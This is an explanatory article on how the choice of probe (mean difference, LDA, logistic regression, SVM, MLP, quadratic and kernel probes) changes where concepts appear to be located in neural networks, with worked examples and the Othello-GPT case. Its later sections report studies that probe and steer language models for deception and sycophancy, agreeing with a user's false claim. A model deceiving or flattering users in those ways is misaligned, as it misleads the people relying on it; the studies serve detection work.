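# Choosing probes for neural network activations, and how the choice affects where concepts are found

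## Probes, activations and what it means to locate a concept

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of an input from a neural network's activations. The property, usually called a concept, may be as narrow as the tense of a verb or as broad as the language of a whole text. Because a network produces activations at many points, researchers can train a probe at each one, compare the scores and say where in the network the concept is located. Researchers who study language models often make such claims, for example that language identity appears in the first layer or that a single neuron represents French.

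A probe's score depends on the network, the probe and the labelled data. Probes differ in the patterns they can detect, so two researchers who study the same concept in the same model may locate it in different layers or neurons. Does a concept's location change with the probe, and if so, which findings stay the same across probes? These questions are hard to answer, partly because "where" can mean at least three different things.

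### The parts of a transformer

Most probing of language models is now done on transformers, the architecture behind current systems. Text enters a transformer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the later steps using a residual stream, a running vector at each token position that starts as the embedding. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into scores for possible next tokens.

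Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information from one token position to another. The MLP works on each position separately. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, write the MLP's contribution at layer $\ell$, leaving attention aside, as

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + W_{\text{proj}}\,a^{(\ell)} + b_{\text{proj}}, \qquad a^{(\ell)} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{fc}}\,\gamma(h^{(\ell-1)}) + b_{\text{fc}}\big).$$

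Here $h$ is the residual stream, $\gamma$ is a normalising step, the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately. The coordinates of $a$ are the neurons. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Researchers probe both $h$ and $a$, and the word "activation" can refer to either.

The difference between the residual stream and neurons matters when someone claims that a concept sits in a single coordinate. Suppose we rotate the residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to compensate. The model's outputs stay the same (apart from a minor complication with normalisation), but every coordinate of the stream now holds a different number. So nothing in the architecture gives an individual coordinate of the stream a meaning of its own. This doesn't work for neurons,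 because rotating a vector before applying $\sigma$ gives a different result from rotating it afterwards. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that such activations have a privileged basis, which gives features some encouragement to line up with individual neurons during training but doesn't guarantee that they will. They reserve the word "neuron" for this case. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), uses the word more broadly, counting any single output dimension of any component as a neuron, including all 768 coordinates of a layer's output in BERT base, an early transformer.

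In trained models the residual stream is less symmetric than the argument suggests. A few of its coordinates take values up to twenty times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) measured the stream's kurtosis in a 200-million-parameter model. Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and should equal 3 if features point in random directions. It was far higher than that, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations. However, a model whose weights they had rotated performed almost as well as before, and models trained with rotations built in did as well as the ordinary one. They tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales updates coordinate by coordinate. A probe restricted to single residual coordinates may therefore find something,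 but it could be due as much to the optimiser as to anything the model needs to work.

Even true neurons often don't correspond neatly to concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in a tiny network that compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and tries to recover them as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all of them were often active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions; at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like a faint trace of its neighbours,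 but this causes little error when features rarely occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues were unsure how far these results apply to real networks, but Gurnee and colleagues found a plausible case in Pythia, a family of open language models. Three neurons each respond to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, but their summed activation separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. Even the best single neuron can therefore detect a concept poorly when its layer represents that concept well.

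### How a probing experiment works

The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings. Other groups were applying it to sentence vectors and translation models at about the same time. Alain and Bengio worked with image classifiers. They froze the network, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer's activations, and compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at many points at once. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, rarely rising along the way.

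That decline occurs because a linear classifier can use the information more easily at deeper layers. The amount of information can't increase with depth, since each layer computes only from the one before. If $y$ is the label, then $I(y; h_{k+1}) \le I(y; h_k)$, where $I$ is mutual information. Alain and Bengio compared a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold more information, but a person can recognize the lion only from the photograph.

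More formally, a probing experiment starts from a frozen model, a set of inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and the activation $h_\ell(x_i)$ that the model produces at layer $\ell$. The researcher chooses a probe family $\mathcal{G}$, for example all linear classifiers, and finds the member that best predicts the labels on a training set:

$$g_\ell = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(g(h_\ell(x_i)),\, y_i\big),$$

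where $L$ is a loss such as cross-entropy. The result of the experiment is the score of $g_\ell$ on held-out examples. Plotted against $\ell$, these scores form a layer profile. As Belinkov points out, the score is a function of the probe and the probing dataset as well as of the model and the data that trained it.

To probe for the concept "this text is French", a researcher first needs labelled text. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) labels French texts 1 and texts in other languages, such as German and Chinese, 0. Gurnee and colleagues drew their sentences from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages, so the subject matter stays roughly constant. If the French examples had been novels and the rest web pages, a probe could have succeeded by distinguishing novels from web pages. Script causes a similar problem,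 because the alphabet alone separates French from Chinese. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) lists script, tokenization and domain as factors that such methods may confuse with language.

Next the researcher runs every sentence through the model and saves the activations. Each sentence yields one vector per token at each layer, so the researcher has to pick one token's vector or combine them all into a single vector $h$; Gurnee and colleagues averaged them. A linear probe learns a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$, and predicts French whenever $w \cdot h + b$ is positive. The researcher fits a probe at every layer and scores each one on held-out sentences to get the profile of scores across layers.

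Published results differ on how accurately probes identify language at each layer. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) covers six models and five languages. Accuracy rose by an average of 76.4 percentage points between layer 0, the embeddings, and layer 1, and stayed above 90% in every later layer. Accuracy at layer 0 was therefore under 24%, about what guessing among five languages would achieve. This is surprisingly low, since many French words exist only in French, and the choice of token or pooling may have contributed. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) follows one model, BLOOM-560M, through training. Early in training, accuracy was high at every layer, with only a slight gain after the first. Later, the final layers kept their accuracy while the middle layers became more language-neutral. The two results need not conflict,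 because the models and set-ups differ, but someone who wanted to know which layer holds French would draw different conclusions from each.

A concept can also be located in units other than a layer. One is a token position, since language might be readable at the end of a sentence but not at its first word. Another is a set of neurons, as when Gurnee and colleagues limited the probe to one neuron and found a neuron for French. A third is a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a few active components. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identifies French features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A concept can also be located in a direction in activation space, such as the probe's own weight vector $w$. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023)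 describes a well-known example, the concept activation vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary between examples with and without the concept. Several directions together span a subspace, which suits a concept with many values, such as language in general. A concept may have a location in one of these units but not in another. For example, under superposition, a layer may have a clear French direction but no French neuron.

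### Readable, formed and used

A concept is *readable* at a place if a probe from a stated family can predict it from the activations there. It is *formed* at a place if the components there compute it or bring it there, making it available to later components. The model *uses* it at a place if changing the concept in the activations there would change the output. A probe score is direct evidence only that the concept is readable.

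A layer can form a concept by changing the form of information or moving it between tokens, but information about the input cannot grow with depth. For example, the word "table" is spelled the same in French and English, so its embedding does not indicate the language of the surrounding text. An attention layer has to move that information from the neighbouring words, which forms the concept of the language at that token.

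Suppose a model forms a representation of French in layer 1, and layers 2 to 10 use it. A probe at layer 20 may still detect French very well, even though layer 20 neither forms the representation nor uses it. As Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021, whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer removes it.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) gives an example of a concept that probes can read from a network that does not use it. The researchers trained pre-transformer sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. Probes still recovered tense from these encoders with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 80% to 83% for encoders trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much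 of the information about tense came from the pretrained word embeddings. When the encoders started from random embeddings instead, accuracy dropped to between 60% and 63%.

The other two claims can also be true on their own, though the French example here has to be invented. In this example, layer 3 records language along two directions of the stream, with a value of +1 or −1 on each. The two signs agree in French text and differ in other text, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe fitted in the usual way does no better than chance, but a probe with a hidden layer can identify French. Layer 8 contains neurons that fire when the signs agree and make French words more likely in the output. French is therefore formed at layer 3 but not used until layer 8, and a linear probe cannot detect it at layer 3 or in layer 8's input. The Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on probing includes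 a failed probe paired with a successful intervention on the activations among the outcomes a researcher should expect. This pattern is probably rare for language, since linear and nonlinear probes differed by less than one percentage point on average in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*.

A neuron can affect a model's output directly or through later components. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) examines a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that is active on German text, and splits the damage from disabling it into direct and indirect effects. It then looks for three-token sequences where the indirect effect is larger, meaning that later parts of the model combine the information that the text is German with the specific tokens.

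The French neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found are harder to judge. Setting one such neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. So a neuron can be a good indicator of French even when the model hardly depends on it. The larger model may still use information about French, since it has about 524,000 neurons to the smaller model's 12,000, and others may carry the same signal. The neuron also fires on French names in text that is not French, so it does not match the concept exactly.

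Researchers disagree on what makes a neuron "language-specific". *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* selects neurons by how closely their activations track the language labels, which shows that the language can be read from them. *CRANE* (2026) rejects that kind of criterion and applies the term only when intervening on the neurons disproportionately harms performance in the target language, which shows that the model uses them. Two lists of "French neurons" based on these definitions could differ without either being wrong.

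## Linear probes and why they find different directions

Two researchers can produce different lists of French neurons even if both ask only where French is readable. There are several standard ways to choose the weights $w$ in a linear probe's score, $w \cdot h + b$, from the same labelled examples. The resulting probes may be almost equally accurate while their weight vectors point in quite different directions. This matters little for detecting French, but it matters a great deal when the neurons with the largest weights are called "French neurons".

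### Four ways to fit a linear probe

The simplest method averages the activations of the French texts, averages those of the other texts, and subtracts:

$$w_{\text{mean}} = \Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0.$$

Papers call this the difference of means or the mass-mean direction. It has no settings to tune. Each neuron's weight depends only on that neuron's two averages, not on how widely the neuron varies among French texts or whether it varies together with other neurons.

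Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes this variation into account. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records the variance of each neuron among texts of the same class and the covariance of each pair. The LDA direction is

$$w_{\text{LDA}} = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

Linear discriminant analysis finds the direction that maximises the squared gap between the two classes' average scores, relative to the variance of the scores within each class. If the activations in both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, no classifier has a lower expected error.

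The difficulty is in estimating $\Sigma_W$. For a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions it has over eight million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than dimensions it has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use this to define a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

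When $\Sigma_W$ has an inverse, the family runs from LDA at $\lambda = 0$ to the mean difference as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

Logistic regression instead searches for the weights that best predict the labels. With $y_i = +1$ for French and $-1$ otherwise, it solves

$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\big) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2.$$

The first term is large for confident mistakes and small for confident correct answers. The second term, an L2 penalty, keeps the weights small. An L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$, sets many weights to exactly zero, so researchers also use it to select neurons. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts the mean difference, which depends only on the two class centres, with logistic regression, which optimises classification over all the training activations and may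 separate the classes better.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) keeps the L2 penalty but changes the loss:

$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)\big) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2.$$

A linear SVM is trained with hinge loss, which is zero for any example on the correct side of the boundary with a score greater than 1 in absolute value. Only examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it therefore determine the direction. Most researchers who compute concept activation vectors use linear SVMs, according to *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022).

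With unlimited data from two Gaussian classes that share a covariance matrix, unpenalised logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA. But probing experiments often have fewer examples than dimensions, and many directions separate the training classes perfectly. As Sadeghi and Becker note, logistic regression then tends toward the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the classes, as its penalty vanishes. An SVM with a vanishing penalty finds this direction too. A very strong L2 penalty instead holds the weights close to zero, where the logistic loss falls fastest along $\Delta\mu$, so the probe's direction approaches the mean difference. The direction of a logistic regression probe can therefore vary considerably with the penalty.

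### A neuron with a large weight and no signal

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and half of the texts are French. The neurons' average activations are (2, 0) in French texts and (0, 0) in other texts, so $\Delta\mu = (2, 0)$. Within each class, both neurons have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Perhaps both neurons respond to sentence length, but only neuron 1 also responds to French.

The mean difference gives neuron 2 no weight. The best threshold on neuron 1 is halfway between the class averages, one standard deviation from each, so the probe classifies $\Phi(1) \approx 84\%$ of texts correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. For LDA,

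$$\Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}2\\ -1.6\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The LDA score is therefore $h_1 - 0.8h_2$. The gap between the class averages is still 2, because neuron 2 has the same average in both classes. But the variance within each class falls to $1 + 0.64 - 2(0.8)(0.8) = 0.36$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.6. The threshold is now $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$ standard deviations from each average, and accuracy rises to about 95%.

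Neuron 2 carries no class signal, and a probe that used it alone would do no better than chance. LDA gives it a large weight because it measures some of the noise in neuron 1, which the probe can then subtract. Neuron 2 therefore ranks just below neuron 1 by the size of its LDA weight, even though its mean difference is zero.

A neuron without signal can even receive a larger weight than one with signal. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels, only the first of which differs between the classes. LDA gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The LDA score has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone, so the second channel helps classification, but its weight would mislead anyone looking for the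 source of the signal.

### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues trace this problem to confusing two kinds of model. A backward model, or decoder, estimates the signal from the measurements, $\hat{s} = w \cdot h$, and its weights $w$ form a filter. A forward model describes how the signal appears in the measurements, $h = a\,s + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise. The vector $a$ is the activation pattern, and each entry gives the strength and sign with which the signal appears in one channel. A filter's entries can't be interpreted this way because they depend on the noise as well as the signal.

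For linear models there is a formula that turns one into the other. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, a study that used it to find which brain areas contributed to a speech decoder, gives it as

$$A = \Sigma_x\, W\, \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1},$$

where the columns of $W$ are filters, the columns of $A$ are patterns, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the measurements and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ that of the decoder's outputs. For a single probe this becomes

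$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h w}{w^\top \Sigma_h w},$$

which is the covariance of each neuron with the probe's score, divided by the variance of the score. Here $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance over all texts and so includes the difference between the classes. In the two-neuron example,

$$\Sigma_h w = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.36\\ 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad w^\top\Sigma_h w = 1.36,$$

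so the pattern is exactly (1, 0). Neuron 2 drops out.

Sadeghi and Becker show that the pattern, $\Sigma_h w_{\text{LDA}}$, is always proportional to the mean difference, $\Delta\mu$. Pahde and colleagues get the same direction by regressing each neuron's activation on the concept label. So when a concept has two values, a researcher can find the pattern by computing the mean difference, without training a decoder.

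The formula describes the probe's score, which is not always a good estimate of the concept. For the filter (1, 0), which uses only neuron 1, the formula gives (1, 0.4). This filter leaves neuron 1's noise in its score, and neuron 2 correlates with that noise, so neuron 2 now appears in the pattern. A probe with a strong penalty has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

Whether a researcher needs the pattern or the filter depends on the claim. Haufe and colleagues compare a surgeon, who needs the pattern to know which tissue takes part in a brain function, with the designer of a brain-computer interface, who needs accurate predictions and can use a filter that puts weight on channels without signal. Likewise, a researcher needs the pattern to show that a neuron's average activation differs between French and other texts, but needs a filter's held-out accuracy on a group of neurons to show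 that French is readable from that group. The filter's individual weights describe what this decoder depends on. Without neuron 2, its accuracy would fall by 11 percentage points. Neither vector shows what the model uses. A later layer that reads both neurons could cancel noise in the same way, and neuron 2 would then matter to the model's processing of French even though it carries no French signal.

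Pahde and colleagues looked for this divergence in trained image classifiers. In one experiment, they added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset so that they could compare activations for the same image with and without it. They did the same with two other concepts in two other datasets. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier, the pattern was closer to the true concept direction than the SVM's weight vector was, but the SVM separated the classes better. The neurons with the largest pattern entries responded to timestamps, whereas some of the SVM's top neurons were unrelated to them. The pattern's closeness to the "true direction" is partly due to how that direction was defined, since it comes from differences between activations, which a mean difference should resemble. The neuron comparison doesn't have this problem, but it relies on looking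 at examples.

### Scaling, penalties and the training loss

A weight also depends on the scale of its neuron's activations. If we multiply neuron 2's activations by ten, its LDA weight shrinks from −0.8 to −0.08 and every prediction stays the same. A ranking by raw weight would now put it far behind neuron 1. Researchers often standardise activations to avoid this, by subtracting each neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

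Standardising also changes some probes. If we compute the mean difference on standardised activations and convert it back to the original units, each neuron's weight is $\Delta\mu_j/\sigma_j^2$ instead of $\Delta\mu_j$, so neurons with little variance gain influence. Logistic regression and SVMs change because they penalise large weights. A neuron with small activations needs a large weight to affect the score, so without standardisation these probes rely more on coordinates with large values, like the few outlying coordinates of the residual stream. Pahde and colleagues found that scaling the inputs brought classifier weights closer to the true concept direction, though the pattern was still closer.

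Whitening goes further than standardising by removing the correlations between neurons and giving every direction in activation space the same variance. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tried whitening on probes that distinguish factual from hallucinated answers. They report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Whitening before L2-penalised logistic regression lowered AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790. They attribute the drop to noise in low-variance directions, which whitening amplifies.

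The strength of the penalty has a clear effect in the two-neuron example. The family $w_\lambda$ is proportional to $(1,\, -0.8/(1+\lambda))$ there, which gives:

| $\lambda$ | Weight of neuron 2 relative to neuron 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LDA) | −0.80 | 95% |
| 1 | −0.40 | 92% |
| 9 | −0.08 | 86% |
| no limit (mean difference) | 0 | 84% |

Accuracy falls steadily only because we know the covariance exactly. When researchers estimate it from too few examples, some regularisation helps. In the three language models that Sadeghi and Becker studied, probes worked best when $\lambda$ was near the average within-class variance per dimension, which was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. Setting $\lambda = 1$ would therefore produce almost the mean difference in Llama but hardly regularise the probe in Gemma. Probes from two papers may not be comparable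 even if both papers report the same penalty on unstandardised activations.

The training loss can matter even when accuracy barely changes. In *How to Probe* (ICLR 2025), Gairola, Böhle and colleagues trained linear probes on frozen image models and varied only the loss. They compared softmax cross-entropy, which makes the classes compete for a total probability of 1, with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. They then used grids of images from different classes to test attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the probe's decision. They scored localisation as the share of positive attribution that fell on the correct image.

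Binary cross-entropy raised this score from 52% to 92% with one common attribution method on a ResNet-50 model pretrained with DINO. For three other pretraining methods, the gains were between 18 and 32 percentage points. In three vision transformers, accuracy differed by at most 1.2 points between the losses, while localisation improved by 0.4 to 15.7 points, depending on the model and attribution method. Two gradient-based methods improved consistently only on models with a special architecture.

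Gairola and colleagues suspect that the softmax is responsible. If $w_c$ is the weight vector for class $c$, then adding the same vector $v$ to every class's weights leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{(w_c+v)\cdot h}}{\sum_k e^{(w_k+v)\cdot h}} = \frac{e^{w_c\cdot h}}{\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot h}}.$$

Infinitely many probes make identical predictions with different weights. Two such probes had localisation scores of 65.7% and 11.9%. Binary cross-entropy removes this freedom, because shifting any class's score changes that class's loss.

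These scores concern places in an image, but the same algebra applies to directions in a language model. A softmax probe for five languages has no unique French vector, because its predictions depend only on the differences between vectors, such as French minus German. An L2 penalty selects the version in which the five vectors sum to zero, so the French vector then represents French relative to the average of the five languages. Adding a sixth language to the dataset may therefore change how neurons rank by that vector.

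### Accuracy, transfer and steering in language models

Recent comparisons on language models judge linear probes by three measures, and no method does best on all of them. The first is accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution, where probes that account for covariance usually do best. Across three models and three datasets, Lee and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.834 with the mean difference, 0.920 with regularised LDA, 0.928 with unpenalised logistic regression and 0.952 with L2-penalised logistic regression. They describe the hallucination signal as overwhelmingly a mean shift, partly because detection fell to chance when they deleted the mean-difference direction. But deleting that direction in the two-neuron example would also reduce accuracy to chance, even though neuron 2 had raised accuracy by 11 points.

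Sadeghi and Becker found an even larger gap for truthfulness and sentiment. The best probes in their family reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The choice matters less when the classes are easy to separate. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the mean difference with logistic regression on Llama 3.1 8B. For deception, three of their five probes scored a perfect 1.000 on held-out examples. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, the two methods scored 0.976 and 0.975 on the final token of the reply.

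Probe methods rank less consistently when they are tested on new kinds of data. An early comparison, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, trained about 1,500 probes on Llama 2 13B, using eight methods and 18 datasets. LDA beat the other methods on the data it was trained on but did clearly worse on other datasets. The remaining methods differed little, although the single best probe was a mean-difference probe, which recovered 92.8% of the accuracy of probes trained directly on the target datasets. Each probe had only 400 training questions for a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, so a poor covariance estimate could explain LDA's failure, and the result may not hold for well-regularised versions.

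In the newer experiments by Bajwa and Poesio, neither logistic regression nor the mean difference transferred best on every task. Logistic regression was better at recognising high-stakes situations in real conversations (0.774 against 0.737 when both averaged over tokens). For deception, the mean difference scored highest on one new dataset, at 0.992, and logistic regression on the other, at 0.706. The mean difference also scored highest on sycophancy about arithmetic, at 0.879. Changing the data often affected scores more than changing the probe. Every high-stakes probe scored between 0.20 and 0.28 lower on real conversations than on synthetic prompts.

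The third measure is steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations while the model runs and observe how its output changes. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at equal side effects, measured as the change in next-token predictions on unrelated sentences. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best probes were. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda$ equal to the average within-class variance, near the best probe, steered 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. For sentiment, it steered 76% to 100% as strongly, but this fell to 22% to 54% when they used the same texts for probing and steering.

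The two-neuron example suggests why. Pushing along $(1, -0.8)$ also lowers neuron 2, although French texts don't have lower values there, and this unnecessary change uses up part of the permitted side effect. Sadeghi and Becker tested a version of this idea in which only the part of the push along $\Delta\mu$ affects behaviour. This version predicted where steering would work best in all six main combinations of model and concept. But it is not the whole explanation, because some intermediate directions steered sentiment 27% to 56% better than the mean difference did. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in two of the three models.

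Bajwa and Poesio also found that the mean difference steered better for deception and high-stakes situations. They mainly measured how far steering moved the model's own yes-or-no judgement of a transcript, on a scale where 1 is the full gap between transcripts with and without the behaviour. At the strongest setting on real conversations, the mean difference moved the high-stakes judgement by 1.34 and logistic regression moved it by 0.32. Although steering changed the model's judgements, it hardly changed the text that the model generated. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fitting method, because Bajwa and Poesio fitted logistic regression to standardised activations but computed the mean difference from raw ones. They also used the mean difference to choose which layers to steer.

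For sycophancy the pattern reversed. The mean difference detected it best, and a logistic regression probe that learned how much to weight each token steered it best. The reversal may have come from the choice of tokens. The mean difference that detected sycophancy best came from the last token, but Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with that version. They used one averaged over the whole reply, where most tokens were the same in sycophantic and candid answers.

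## Nonlinear probes and how to limit what the probe computes itself

Linear probes differ in how they choose their weights, but all of them score an activation with a weighted sum. Suppose a layer records language in two coordinates, which have the same sign in French text and opposite signs in other text. No weighted sum can separate French from the rest, so a researcher needs a nonlinear probe, which can combine coordinates in other ways. Such a probe can find more patterns, but it may also carry out a computation that the network never does, and then its score is weaker evidence about the layer.

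### Three kinds of nonlinear probe

The most common nonlinear probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer, usually called an MLP probe:

$$s(h) = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the activation and sets negative results to zero. The output layer then takes a weighted sum of the hidden units. Two hidden units are enough for the French example, because

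$$\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2) + \text{ReLU}(-h_1-h_2) = |h_1+h_2|,$$

which is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. With enough hidden units, an MLP probe can approximate any continuous function of the activations over a bounded region.

A quadratic probe adds a weight for every product of two coordinates:

$$s(h) = h^\top A h + w\cdot h + b,$$

where $A$ is a symmetric matrix. In the French example the single product $h_1h_2$ is enough. Quadratic probes are easier to inspect than MLP probes, because the eigenvectors of $A$ with the largest eigenvalues (in absolute value) show along which directions the score curves most. But $A$ is as large as the covariance matrix in LDA, so it helps to compress the activations first.

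A kernel probe compares a new activation with the training examples $h_i$:

$$s(h) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(h_i, h) + b, \qquad k(h_i,h) = e^{-\gamma\lVert h_i-h\rVert^2}.$$

Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$. When $\gamma$ is large, only training examples very close to $h$ affect the score, so the probe does little more than look up the nearest ones. When $\gamma$ is small, the boundary becomes smooth and can approach that of a linear probe. The kernel $k(h_i,h) = (h_i\cdot h+1)^2$ instead gives a quadratic probe. Attention probes are also nonlinear, but mainly because they learn which tokens to weight most.

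### One result with two explanations

Suppose an MLP probe detects French at some layer and a linear probe does no better than chance. The model may represent the concept in a nonlinear form that later layers decode, as layer 8 did in the invented example. Or the two signs may represent unrelated facts that the model uses separately, and only the probe multiplies them. The activations could be the same in both cases, so we can't determine which explanation is right by training a probe on them.

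Linear probes have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a vision model has one direction for "red" and another, at right angles to it, for "triangle". The activation's projection onto each direction is 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. The two projections then add up to 2 for a red triangle and at most 1 for anything else, so a linear probe with a threshold of 1.5 detects red triangles perfectly, even if the model has no separate representation of red triangles.

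Restricting a probe to linear functions reduces what it can compute itself, but it can still compute a great many concepts. If a layer stores ten independent yes-or-no features along perpendicular directions, a linear probe can detect any combination that requires some features, forbids others and ignores the rest, which gives $3^{10} - 1 = 59{,}048$ combinations. Noise would make the longer ones hard to read, but most of what the probe could find would still be combinations that the model may never use. An MLP probe can also detect "red or a triangle, but not both", which a linear probe can't.

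### Othello and the choice of labels

The best-known case of this ambiguity is Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained in *Emergent World Representations* to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and every move must flip at least one of the opponent's discs. The training data contained only the squares the players chose, not the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the model hadn't simply memorised games.

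Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the range of error rates across the eight layers.

| Probe | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4–23.1% | 26.7–28.9% |
| One hidden layer | 1.7–11.3% | 25.4–26.4% |

A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. The linear probes did only slightly better than that, so they apparently learned which squares were occupied but little about colour. The MLP probes found the colours too, but only in the trained network, so they weren't just computing the board from traces of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

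The conclusion about linear form depended on the labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that Othello-GPT records each disc's colour relative to the player whose turn it is, as "mine" or "yours". With these labels, a linear probe works well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports 90.8% accuracy at the first layer, rising to 99.5% at the last three. It also explains why the network might use this scheme, since finding a legal move only requires telling the player's own discs from the opponent's.

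The two sets of labels are related in the same way as the two signs in the French example. Let $s$ be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let $t$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when $st = +1$. A linear probe can read $s$ and $t$ separately but can't multiply them. Since an MLP probe can compute the product, the original probes were probably combining the owner of each disc with the player to move. Training one linear probe on Black's turns and another on White's would also have recovered the colours, because $t$ is constant within each set of turns.

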